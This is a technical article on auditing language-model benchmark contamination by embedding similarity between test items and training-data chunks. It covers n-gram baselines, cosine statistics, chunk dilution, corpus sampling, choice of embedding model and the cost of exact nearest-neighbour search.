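# Measuring benchmark contamination by embedding similarity between test items and training data

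## What the similarity check measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the share it gets right. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, HumanEval of 164 short Python functions to complete, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. People use these scores to estimate how well a model would do on other problems of the same kind, but the estimates are reliable only if the model was not trained on the questions. A benchmark is contaminated when the training data contain its questions or close equivalents. Training corpora are too large for anyone to rule this out by reading them.

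To check for contamination by embedding similarity, an auditor turns every test item and every passage of training text into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to each item's, and judges from those passages whether the item leaked into the training data. The method requires access to the training data, so it suits developers, and outsiders who study a model whose training data is public.

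Training data come in two stages. Pretraining data are large amounts of web pages, books and code, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training data are a far smaller collection of worked examples, ranked answers and practice problems that turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that for Olmo 3, a model with a public training corpus, the main pretraining mix takes up 6 terabytes and the three post-training sets total about 4.4 gigabytes. Test items can enter at either stage. A web crawl may pick up a forum page where someone posted a test question, or a post-training set may include an older dataset that already contained it.

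Training on a question together with its answer makes a model more likely to produce that answer to that question, whether or not it has learned the method. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents this effect in four public base models, which were released before any post-training. After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the next four in the test set, none of which was in its prompt, along with their reference solutions and an original typo ("examble"). Across many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided, so 16.6 points is the most that memorizing the detected items can have added to its average.

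Training on test questions can inflate a model's score even when the questions are reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on a reworded version of the whole GSM8K test set, and its score on the original questions rose from 28.7 to 95.3. An accidental leak is unlikely to include the whole test set, so this result shows how large the inflation can get rather than how much a few stray copies would add.

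### Matching strings

The oldest way to look for test items in a corpus is n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. The auditor checks whether every n-gram in the test item also appears in the training data.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the report on OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) looked for runs of n consecutive words that appeared in both a test item and a training document, ignoring case and punctuation. They set n for each benchmark based on the length of its shorter items, with a minimum of 8 for ordinary tasks and a maximum of 13. They labelled an item "dirty" if it shared at least one run with any training document, and "clean" otherwise.

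Later methods kept the idea but changed the details. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describe these changes. A more recent version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), scores each item by the share of its 50-character substrings that appear anywhere in the corpus.

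| Check | Length of run | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 words | Report the share of the test set's runs that occur in the training data |
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 words | One shared run makes the item dirty |
| PaLM | 8 words | The item counts if at least 70% of its runs occur |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | Look up three random substrings of the item |
| Llama 2 | More than 10 tokens | Allow up to four mismatches; score the share of tokens inside a match |
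| *Infini-gram mini* | 50 characters | Below 20% of substrings found is clean, 80% or more is dirty, the rest suspicious |

These rules can give different results for the same item. If a test item shares one run of nine tokens with the corpus and n is 8, counting tokens gives nine, while counting n-grams gives two, because two windows of eight fit inside nine. Stock phrases also cause problems, because the wording of a template used throughout a benchmark will match text all over the web. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed scoring only the longest match instead of adding up scattered fragments.

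All the variants depend on the wording staying largely the same. One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question asks how much she makes a day ($18). In the version that Yang and colleagues had a language model write, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", Janet "consumes" three of them, and the answer is still $18. The original has 52 words and so contains 40 runs of thirteen words, none of which occurs in the rewording. The longest runs the two texts share are four words long, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", so an 8-gram check misses the pair too. A 50-character check also misses it, because these runs are only about half that length. Yet a model that had learned to answer one version would need to learn little more to answer the other.

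String matching also flags test items that aren't contaminated. In the GPT-3 analysis, it flagged 94% of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because the source passages were online. Brown and colleagues found that the matching documents contained only those passages, not the questions or answers. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the report on Microsoft's small coding model phi-1, describes both false alarms and misses in one dataset. A 13-gram comparison between HumanEval and some 880,000 synthetic Python exercises flagged four HumanEval problems, all of them false alarms. One pair matched because both texts define the frequency of an integer with the same sentence, though they ask for different things. The comparison also missed an exercise that asks for the two closest holes on a line, even though the same few lines of code solve it and a HumanEval problem that asks for the two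 closest numbers in a list.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network assigns to a text. Training on many pairs of texts that belong together pushes the vectors in each pair towards the same direction. "Lay" and "produce" are different strings, but swapping one for the other in a sentence about ducks and eggs should change the vector little. The check relies on this learned tendency, which is not guaranteed to hold for any particular pair.

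Cosine similarity compares directions. For a test item with vector t and a passage with vector x,

$$\cos(t,x)=\frac{t\cdot x}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the test item's embedding is t = (3, 4), which has length 5.

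- A passage at (4, 3) also has length 5. The numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.
- A passage at (6, 8) points the same way and is twice as long. The cosine is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, because length cancels out.
- A passage at (5, 0) gives 15/25 = 0.6.
- A passage at (4, −3) stands at a right angle to the item and gives 0.

Some audits report straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(t, x), so each measure can be calculated from the other. The phi-1 report used distance. One of its examples pairs two functions that each return the sum and the product of a list. Their distance is 0.16, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.987.

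### Two statistics for each test item

Training documents are often long, so the auditor cuts them into chunks, passages of limited length, and embeds each one. Every test item then has a cosine with every chunk in the corpus D, possibly billions of numbers, and the check has to boil them down. The usual choice is the maximum similarity:

$$s_{\max}(t)=\max_{x\in D}\cos(t,x)$$

The alternative is the k-nearest-neighbour similarity, the mean over the k closest chunks, written here as N_k(t):

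$$s_k(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in N_k(t)}\cos(t,x)$$

An item's maximum similarity to the training chunks and its mean similarity to the k nearest chunks are the same when k = 1, but for larger k they can rank items in opposite orders. For example, an item whose five nearest chunks score 0.97, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 has a maximum of 0.97 and a mean of 0.59. A second item whose nearest chunks score 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 has a maximum of 0.81 and a mean of 0.79. The first looks like a question that someone pasted once into an otherwise unrelated corpus. The second is in a dense region of similar text, perhaps a popular exercise type with thousands of variants, and may have no duplicate.

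The maximum similarity, s_max, is the same whether the training data contains one copy of a test item or five hundred. The mean over the k nearest neighbours reflects the density of similar text, and a single copy barely changes it when k is large. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, computed both statistics against all of C4 and the Pile, two pretraining corpora, with k = 1,000. At that k, replacing one neighbour at 0.5 with a verbatim copy at 1.0 raises the mean by 0.0005. They were studying whether similarity predicts accuracy, and density is a reasonable thing to measure for that purpose, but the maximum is usually more useful for finding leaked test items.

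Neither statistic can fall when the corpus grows, because extra passages only add candidates. Either can therefore rise for an item from one generation of training data to the next, even if no test data has leaked.

Audits often publish the distribution of s_max over a benchmark. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), which describes a system that supplies a model with retrieved reasoning traces, reports a mean of 0.864, a 99th percentile of 0.894 and a maximum of 0.898 for 500 competition maths problems. The system's developers had already removed everything above 0.90, so the absence of higher values results from the filter and adds no separate evidence that the corpus is clean. The mean is more informative because it shows that a typical problem still had a neighbour within 0.04 of the cut-off after the removal.

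### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

A high cosine similarity can reflect several relations between two texts. One is exact duplication, where a passage contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. For example, a homework site might reproduce Janet's question with different line breaks.

A near duplicate differs from the original item only in small details. In *Platypus*, Lee, Hunter and Ruiz (2023) found a training question that asks how many edges a complete graph with 10 vertices has. The test version explains what "complete" means and then asks the same question, so both answers are 45. An item with different numbers is also a near duplicate, but its answer can change. If the number of eggs Janet's ducks laid were changed to 20, a memorised "$18" would be wrong and only the method would carry over.

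Two items are semantic duplicates if their content is equivalent, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if they share little wording. The reworded Janet question is an example, as are the two holes on a line. Spiesberger and colleagues give another from MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' Python tasks. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training passage performs the same task. The test item's reference solution uses a stack, while the training passage uses a function that calls itself, so nearly every line of code differs.

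Other pairs only look alike. Lee and colleagues show two calculus problems about the volume formed by rotating the region between y = x and y = x². The rotation is about the x-axis in one and the y-axis in the other, so the answers are 2π/15 and π/6. They classified the pair as "similar but different", though a stricter reader might object that anyone who can solve the first can nearly solve the second. They also had a "gray-area" group, which includes an anatomy question whose correct option is "epidermis" in the training data and "skin" in the test.

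Researchers disagree about which matches count as contamination. Lee and colleagues counted only the almost verbatim group, although they also deleted the other two groups. Yang and colleagues count any rewording or translation that keeps the meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues also include a training task that is more general than the test item, reasoning that solving the general case solves the specific one. The same corpus can look clean under the first definition and badly contaminated under the third, so a contamination figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

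None of these categories establishes where a passage came from. A training passage can match a test item because the benchmark's own content reached the training data, or because someone wrote the same thing independently. For example, flattening a list is a standard exercise, and many programmers have written it up without ever seeing the MBPP benchmark. Both cases count as contamination, but only the first is leakage, and embedding similarity can't distinguish them.

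### From 13-grams to embeddings

OpenAI counted shared 8-grams in its 2019 GPT-2 report. The better-known check came a year later with GPT-3. A bug had left many overlaps in the training data and retraining cost too much, so Brown and colleagues measured the remaining overlap instead. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) describes a forerunner of s_max that also scores each test item by its most similar training item. It measures similarity as the cosine between word counts, so synonyms still count as different words.

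Neural embeddings were first used to check fine-tuning sets, which are small enough to compare in full. In 2023 Lee and colleagues manually reviewed every question in their Open-Platypus set whose similarity to a benchmark question was above 0.80, and phi-1's developers used embedding distance to search their code exercises. Yang and colleagues then added an LLM judge, a language model that checks the closest matches and labels the duplicates. In 2026 Spiesberger and colleagues used the same combination of search and judge on a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data.

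### The steps in order

A complete check runs as follows.

1. Prepare the text. Decide whether each test item goes in with or without its answer, cut the training documents into chunks, and embed both with the same model.
2. Search the corpus for the chunks nearest to each item, and record s_max, s_k or both.
3. Set a threshold, or a fixed number of matches per item, that decides which pairs deserve a closer look.
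4. Verify those pairs. A person or an LLM judge reads each one and decides whether it is a duplicate. The share of items with at least one confirmed duplicate is the benchmark's coverage.
5. Test whether the duplicates raised the score, for instance by comparing items that have them with items that do not, or by training one model with them and one without.
6. Remove the duplicates from the training data before the next model trains on it, which is called decontamination.

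## Preparing the text and choosing an embedding model

Before searching, the auditor must decide which part of each test item to embed, how to split the training documents, how much of the corpus to include and which embedding model to use. A bad choice on any of these can make the search miss a duplicate. Later steps can't recover it, because they use only the passages that the search returns.

### Which part of the item to embed

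A test item has a question and often answer options, a worked answer or a reference solution. Training passages may contain any of these parts. A forum post may have only the question and a code repository only the solution, while an instruction-tuning set usually has both, as a prompt and a response. Spiesberger and colleagues matched the test text to the format of the data they were searching. For MBPP, they embedded the task descriptions and solutions separately when searching the pretraining data, and joined the two when searching the instruction data.

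A toy model shows why the format matters. Suppose a text's vector is the sum of the vectors of its parts, scaled to length 1. Each part's vector also has length 1, and unrelated parts stand at right angles to each other. If we treat an MBPP item's description d and solution s as unrelated, the item's vector is (d + s)/√2. A training passage that contains only the description then has this cosine with the item:

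$$d\cdot\frac{d+s}{\sqrt{2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71$$

The cosine is well below 1 even though the whole question leaked. It would have been exactly 1 if the auditor had embedded only the description.

Extra text can also create false matches. Take two multiple-choice items with unrelated questions q₁ and q₂ and the same answer options o. In the toy model their cosine is

$$\frac{(q_1+o)\cdot(q_2+o)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

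Two different questions can look similar because they share the same answer options. Yang and colleagues give an example of this for n-gram overlap, using a pair from MMLU's abstract algebra questions. Both items present two statements about groups and offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", but the statements are different. Their test results suggest that such false alarms are common. They tested a 10-gram check on 100 random pairs and 100 verbatim pairs from each subject. Assuming that the check caught every verbatim copy, its scores imply 16 false alarms among the random pairs in abstract algebra and 45 in US history.

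Dropping the options avoids this problem but loses information. A question such as "Which of the following statements is correct?" has almost no content without its options. It's safer to embed each item twice, with and without the options, and search with both vectors.

Some auditors also normalise the text. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of maths problems in Bangla, compared 435 candidate test problems with 1,030 training problems after converting Bangla numerals to English ones, removing spaces and punctuation, and putting everything in lower case. It then ran a second comparison with a placeholder in place of every number and Latin variable, to catch problems that reuse a template with new numbers. The only problem this flagged was a false positive. It involved finding a least common multiple, while its match involved finding a greatest common divisor, and only boilerplate was left to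 compare once the numbers were removed.

*MathShikkha* compared characters, but an auditor can also mask numbers before embedding, with the same risk. Masking also misses many reused templates. Yang and colleagues describe one GSM8K pair as differing only in numbers, but the names and the order of the information differ too. The test question is about Emil, his father and his brother, and the training question is about Diane, Alex and Allison. One question gives the current age first, and the other gives it later. Both ask for the sum of two ages and can be solved with the same steps (the answers are 50 and 47).

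Preparing code for embedding includes deciding what to do with comments and names. *SACL* (2025) removed docstrings (the descriptions at the top of functions) and replaced function and variable names with dummies such as "func_0". It found that embedding models rely heavily on this text, rather than on what the code does, when they retrieve code. Two functions that do the same job under different names can therefore have embeddings that are far apart.

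Removing all names and comments is a poor solution, though. *Recall Before Rerank* (2026) found that retrieval improved when a language model rewrote both the query and the codebase in one consistent style, especially with weaker embedding models. Removing the comments after the rewrite made retrieval worse, and normalising every textual feature gave the worst results of the rewriting methods. For an audit, this suggests making the style consistent but keeping the comments. Rewriting is realistic only for small collections, such as post-training sets.

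### Chunk length and dilution

Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of between 50 and 2,048 tokens. A short test question takes up only a small part of a 2,048-token chunk, and the rest of the text moves the chunk's embedding away from the question's.

The toy model gives the size of this dilution. Suppose a chunk consists of m unrelated parts of equal weight, one of which is the test item t. The sum of m unit vectors at right angles has length √m, so

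$$\cos(t,x)=\frac{t\cdot(t+u_2+\dots+u_m)}{\sqrt{m}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

A 128-token question makes up a quarter of a 512-token chunk, and its cosine with the chunk is 0.5. In a 2,048-token chunk it makes up one sixteenth, and the cosine falls to 0.25, even though both chunks contain the question word for word.

Real documents usually stick to a topic, so their parts are related. If every two parts have cosine ρ with each other, the formula becomes

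$$\cos(t,x)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

The cosine now falls more slowly and never goes below √ρ. But a chunk on the same topic also scores high even if it does not contain the item. The table compares the cases, with ρ = 0.5 for related text.

| Parts in the chunk | Unrelated text, item present | Related text, item present | Related text, item absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
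| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With related text, a chunk that contains the item scores 0.50 higher than one that doesn't when each chunk has one part, 0.16 higher when each has four, and only 0.04 higher when each has 16. Long chunks are therefore a problem even when their scores are high. A page of school maths that includes Janet's question may score barely higher than one that doesn't.

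Adding up the vectors of a document's parts, as the toy model does, is a fair approximation of how real embedding models behave. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) approximated each document's vector as a weighted sum of its sentences' vectors. Across eight models and five datasets, the best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average. Sentences near the start tended to get more weight, even after the researchers had shuffled the sentence order.

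*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) cut passages into thirds and measured the cosine between each third and the whole passage. Across six models and two datasets, the averages ran from 0.69 to 0.93. The toy model gives 0.58 for three unrelated parts and 0.82 for three related parts with ρ = 0.5, so the related case fits ordinary prose much better. The unrelated case is closer to a test question pasted into a page about something else.

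The position of the answer within a passage also affects whether a search finds the passage. In the same experiments, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 out of 100 on a retrieval measure when the answer to the query was in the first 100 characters of a passage, and 71.1 when it came after the first 500. NV-Embed-v2 fell only from 93.0 to 90.7. A test question at the bottom of a long chunk is therefore easier to miss than the same question at the top, to a degree that depends on the model.

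Shorter, overlapping chunks help with both problems. If chunks are 512 tokens long and each overlaps the next by 128, any item of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, and the auditor embeds about a third more tokens than without overlap. Ideally, chunks are about as long as the test items, but item length varies a lot between benchmarks. A MuSR item is a long murder mystery, while an MBPP description may be a single sentence. Dilution can also occur in reverse when an item is long, because a training passage that contains only a quarter of the item would score 0.5 in the toy model. Splitting the item into parts and searching for each one avoids this.

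The lower limit on length also matters because it can exclude short questions. In MATH, a set of competition problems, Yang and colleagues found the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and a rewording of it, each about ten words long. A 50-token minimum would discard a passage that contained only that question, but would keep the question if it came with a worked solution of reasonable length.

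### Searching a sample

Embedding an entire pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute, so Spiesberger and colleagues used a 1% sample for their Olmo 3 audit. They stratified the sample so that each source kept its share of the total.

If an item has c copies in the corpus and each has an independent 1% chance of being in the sample, the probability that the sample holds at least one is

$$P=1-0.99^{c}$$

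| Copies in the corpus | Chance that a 1% sample holds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 230 | 90% |

A 1% sample with no matches is therefore weak evidence against rare leaks. Even if the corpus contained 299 copies of a test item, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of catching an item, the auditor needs to sample about 21% of the corpus if the item appears ten times, and 90% if it appears once.

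Sampling the corpus can also make a benchmark's coverage look far too low. Suppose the corpus contained exactly one copy of each of HumanEval's 164 problems. With perfect detection, a full search would give a coverage of 100%, but a search of a 1% sample would find only one or two problems on average, or about 1% coverage.

The formula assumes that copies enter the sample independently, which is false when several are in the same file. If someone uploaded all of HumanEval as a single file and the auditor samples whole files, there's a 1% chance of finding every problem and a 99% chance of finding none. If 230 copies are spread over ten files, they count as only ten, and the chance of finding any drops from 90% to 10%. So a sampled search is much better at finding popular exercises, which appear in thousands of places, than at finding one leaked test file. Spiesberger and colleagues searched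 the post-training data in full, so the second problem doesn't arise there.

### The 2023 detection tests

The remaining choice is the embedding model. Yang and colleagues ran an early test of how well embeddings detect reworded test items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they assembled 100 pairs of a test question and its rewording, and 100 random pairs of questions. They then repeated the test with Chinese translations in place of the rewordings. The embedding methods flagged a pair if its cosine similarity was above 0.5.

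They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the method flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A perfect method scores 1, and guessing at random scores 0.5 on this test.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, reworded | Sociology, Chinese | US history, reworded | US history, Chinese |
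|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| LLM judge | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The English model was excellent on reworded algebra but nearly useless on translated algebra, where its score of 0.179 means it found about 10 of the 100 duplicates. The multilingual model handled the translations well but scored only 0.111 on reworded US history. False alarms can't explain a score that low, because flagging all 200 pairs would score 0.667, so the model must have missed at least 89 of the 100 rewordings. This is odd, since one would expect an English rewording to be closer to the original than a Chinese translation. At the least, it shows that a model can do well on one subject and fail on another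 at the same threshold.

For HumanEval, Yang and colleagues rewrote the Python solutions in Python, C and JavaScript. They compared the English model, at a threshold of 0.6, with embeddings from Code Llama, Meta's language model for code, at a threshold of 0.9.

| Method | Python | C | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code Llama embeddings | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
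| English embedding model | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| LLM judge | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

Both embedding models did well within Python and worse across languages. The small English model beat Code Llama in every column, perhaps because Code Llama was trained to generate code rather than to compare it. The different thresholds may also have contributed.

These models are now old, and the test was easier than an audit because half of its pairs were duplicates, while almost no pairs in a training corpus are. A method that wrongly flags one random pair in 100 would do very well on this test, but would produce 10,000 false alarms per item in a corpus of a million chunks. Many chunks in the corpus would also be much closer to the item than a random question from the same subject is.

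### What newer models detect

Newer embedding models are much larger. Spiesberger and colleagues used NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which ranked second on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a broad collection of retrieval, classification and clustering tasks. NVIDIA built it from the language model Llama 3.1 8B by letting every token attend to all the others, instead of only to earlier ones, and fine-tuning the whole network (*Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B*, 2025). The model embeds a text by averaging its final internal vectors over all tokens, which gives one vector with 4,096 entries. The input also includes an instruction that describes the task, which an auditor has to keep fixed for cosines to be comparable.

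A high rank on MTEB does not guarantee that a model recognises equivalent problems. In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 270 pairs of mathematical statements that are equivalent but come from different fields. One pair defines the identity map once in set theory and once in category theory. They embedded all 540 statements and checked how often a statement's partner was its nearest neighbour, or among its 20 nearest. They also tested how well the models find duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the duplicates are near the top of the results.

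| Model | Partner is nearest | Partner in nearest 20 | MathOverflow duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 88.9% | 0.855 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 78.1% | 0.859 |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4% | 64.6% | 0.778 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8% | 31.7% | 0.730 |
| MathLeap-Octen-8B (tuned for maths) | 28.9% | 89.8% | 0.816 |

The models mostly grouped statements by terminology rather than content, and the Olmo 3 audit's model did worst. But the pairs are extreme, because Ye and colleagues edited them to sound as different as possible, and leaked test questions rarely change field. The gap between the models is much smaller on the MathOverflow task, which is closer to what an audit needs. These results give a reason to think that Spiesberger and colleagues' search missed some heavily reworded duplicates, but they don't show that it failed, since it counted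 duplicates in programming benchmarks, not in graduate maths.

The last row shows a risk of using specialised models. After Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Octen-Embedding-8B on formal and informal versions of the same theorems, it got better at matching equivalent statements but worse at finding duplicate forum questions.

A specialised model isn't always best for code either. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) compares five ways of finding a function from its description or name. The general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did best, putting the right function in the top ten 68% of the time, and SFR-Embedding-Code-400M, a model for code, came second. On a measure of how high the right function ranked, Qwen's score was nearly double that of BM25, a standard method that matches words. But finding code from a description is easier than recognising two differently written solutions to the same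 task, because many descriptions share words with the comments and names in the code.

Some models still match translations poorly. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) found good alignment between languages only in models trained on translated pairs or with a semantic-similarity objective. In *LionGuard 2* (2025), the average cosine similarity between English sentences and their Chinese translations was 0.76 with arctic-embed-l-v2.0 and 0.66 with embed-v4.0. For Tamil translations, the averages were 0.74 and 0.35. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore miss a translation with average similarity in either language with either model, and with embed-v4.0 a Tamil translation of a test item might score no higher than an unrelated passage.

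### Small edits that change the meaning

Embeddings also make the opposite mistake of giving high scores to texts that differ in a crucial word. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants are identical except that one has "may very well be" and the other has "may be". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests embedding models on sentences with controlled edits. Reversing a sentence's polarity caused errors in 29% of cases, and making a sentence less specific caused errors in 10%.

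Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses a cosine similarity threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One instruction was to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness. A version that replaced "withhold" with "administer" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, far above the software's threshold of 0.60. Changed quantities were even harder to detect than negation. In 93% of comparisons in one set of examples, a sentence with an altered quantity or unit was closer to the original than a faithful rewording was.

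Much of this comes from shared wording. A reversal usually changes a word or two, while a faithful rewording changes most of them. When Frias compared reversals and rewordings that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the rewording higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. So the best models represent the difference in meaning, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it. Frias used only ten original sentences for each of two tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

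Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 54% on the original whole numbers and 70% on numbers with a percent sign.

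This weakness is partly useful for a contamination check. If a training problem copies a GSM8K question with new numbers, an embedding search will probably find it, because changing the numbers barely changes the vector. But the search also returns problems where a small change makes a different task, such as "largest" instead of "smallest". A judge who reads the pairs can reject these false alarms. Duplicates that score too low are a bigger problem, because the judge never sees them. It therefore makes sense to choose an embedding model that misses fewer duplicates, even if it returns more false alarms.

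### Testing a model on known duplicates

Most embedding models learn from search queries and matching passages, which may not prepare them for pretraining data. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) used several models to pick varied subsets of the Pile and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each subset. Random selection gave an average score of 51.9 on 23 tasks. The off-the-shelf embedding models gave 52.9 to 53.3, and embeddings from a small language model they had trained on the Pile gave 53.8.

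The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version concludes that off-the-shelf embeddings are "not well-suited" to this kind of data selection. The preprint, however, called all the tested embeddings useful, which fits the small differences in score. Choosing varied training data also differs from finding duplicates. Texts that were close together in the study often shared a theme but had different content, and an audit has to tell those apart from real duplicates.

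An auditor can test candidate models by making duplicates of benchmark items and checking whether each model ranks them above other passages. Spiesberger and colleagues used a related test to compare similarity measures. For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write five rewordings of each task description and several new solutions, which had to pass the benchmark's tests and differ enough from each other in their characters. Across MBPP, MuSR and CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, cosine similarity in most cases separated the duplicates from other pairs better than several measures of word overlap.

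The non-duplicates in such a test need as much care as the duplicates. Every model scores well when they are random passages. A better set includes real passages on the same topic and altered items that keep most of the wording but change the task. The duplicates should range from light edits to complete rewrites and translations, because a model's average score can hide a failure on one of these types.

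It also helps if someone else writes a second set of pairs. Frias tried to improve on the cosine threshold with a rule that also used word overlap. The rule scored 0.75 on one set of examples but only 0.53, close to chance, on a set from a separate writing session, where the faithful rewordings had a different amount of word overlap with the originals.

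## Finding nearest neighbours across a whole corpus

After embedding every test item and chunk, the auditor looks for the chunks with the highest cosine similarity to each item. An exact search compares every item with every chunk. An approximate search skips most of these comparisons, which saves time but can miss some neighbours. Exact search is practical more often than one might expect, because producing the embeddings takes far more computation than comparing them.

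### Exact search

The auditor first divides every vector by its length, so that the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. The embedding model also has to be given the same instruction for test items and training data. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* describes a retrieval mode in which only the query has an instruction, and in that mode even a verbatim copy of a test item would have a cosine below 1 with the original.

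A thousand test vectors with 4,096 entries of two bytes each take up only 8 MB, so they can stay in memory while the corpus passes by in batches:

```
T = normalise(embed(test_items))        # 1,000 x 4,096
best[i] = empty list, for each item i

for batch in corpus:                    # e.g. 100,000 chunks
    X = normalise(embed(batch))         # or read stored vectors
    S = T times X-transposed            # 1,000 x 100,000 cosines
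    for each item i:
        add row i of S, with chunk ids, to best[i]
        keep only the k highest in best[i]

s_max[i] = highest score in best[i]
s_k[i]   = mean of the scores in best[i]
```

Suppose k is 2 and the first batch gives an item the scores 0.41, 0.72 and 0.55. The list keeps 0.72 and 0.55. If the next batch gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.91, the list becomes 0.91 and 0.72. Dropping the other scores is safe because a chunk outside the top two so far cannot be in the final top two. For the same reason, several machines can each search part of the corpus and then merge their lists.

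If a corpus contains 500 copies of one forum page, they can fill a test item's list of 100 nearest neighbours and push out a reworded version with a lower score. Keeping one entry per distinct text, with a count of its copies, prevents this. Large datasets can also crowd out small ones. Spiesberger and colleagues drew up to 100 matches per item from each of Olmo 3's five training datasets separately, so the pretraining sample couldn't displace matches from the much smaller post-training sets. A histogram of all the cosine similarities for each item is also worth keeping, because it shows how unusual the top scores are and takes almost no extra computation to record in the same pass.

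### What the Olmo 3 search cost

Spiesberger and colleagues ran an exact search, computing the cosine similarity between every benchmark item and every text they had embedded. The texts, about 350 million of them, came from 260 GB of data and took about two days to embed on eight H100 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours.

With 4,096 entries per vector and two bytes per entry, the vectors take up

$$350{,}000{,}000\times 4{,}096\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 2.9\ \text{TB}$$

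This is about eleven times the size of the text. The figure would be the same for Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, a newer embedding model that also has 4,096 dimensions (NVIDIA, 2026).

Comparing 1,000 items with all of these vectors takes 1,000 × 350,000,000 × 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. An H100 performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so the arithmetic takes a few seconds on one GPU. Reading the vectors takes longer, about ten minutes from a drive that delivers 5 GB per second.

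Embedding the corpus takes far more computation than comparing the embeddings, because every token has to pass through the whole neural network, which takes about two operations per parameter. At about four bytes per token, 260 GB of text is 65 billion tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 10²¹ operations to embed it, more than 300,000 times as many as the comparison needs. The total therefore depends mostly on the size of the corpus, and adding another thousand test items barely increases it.

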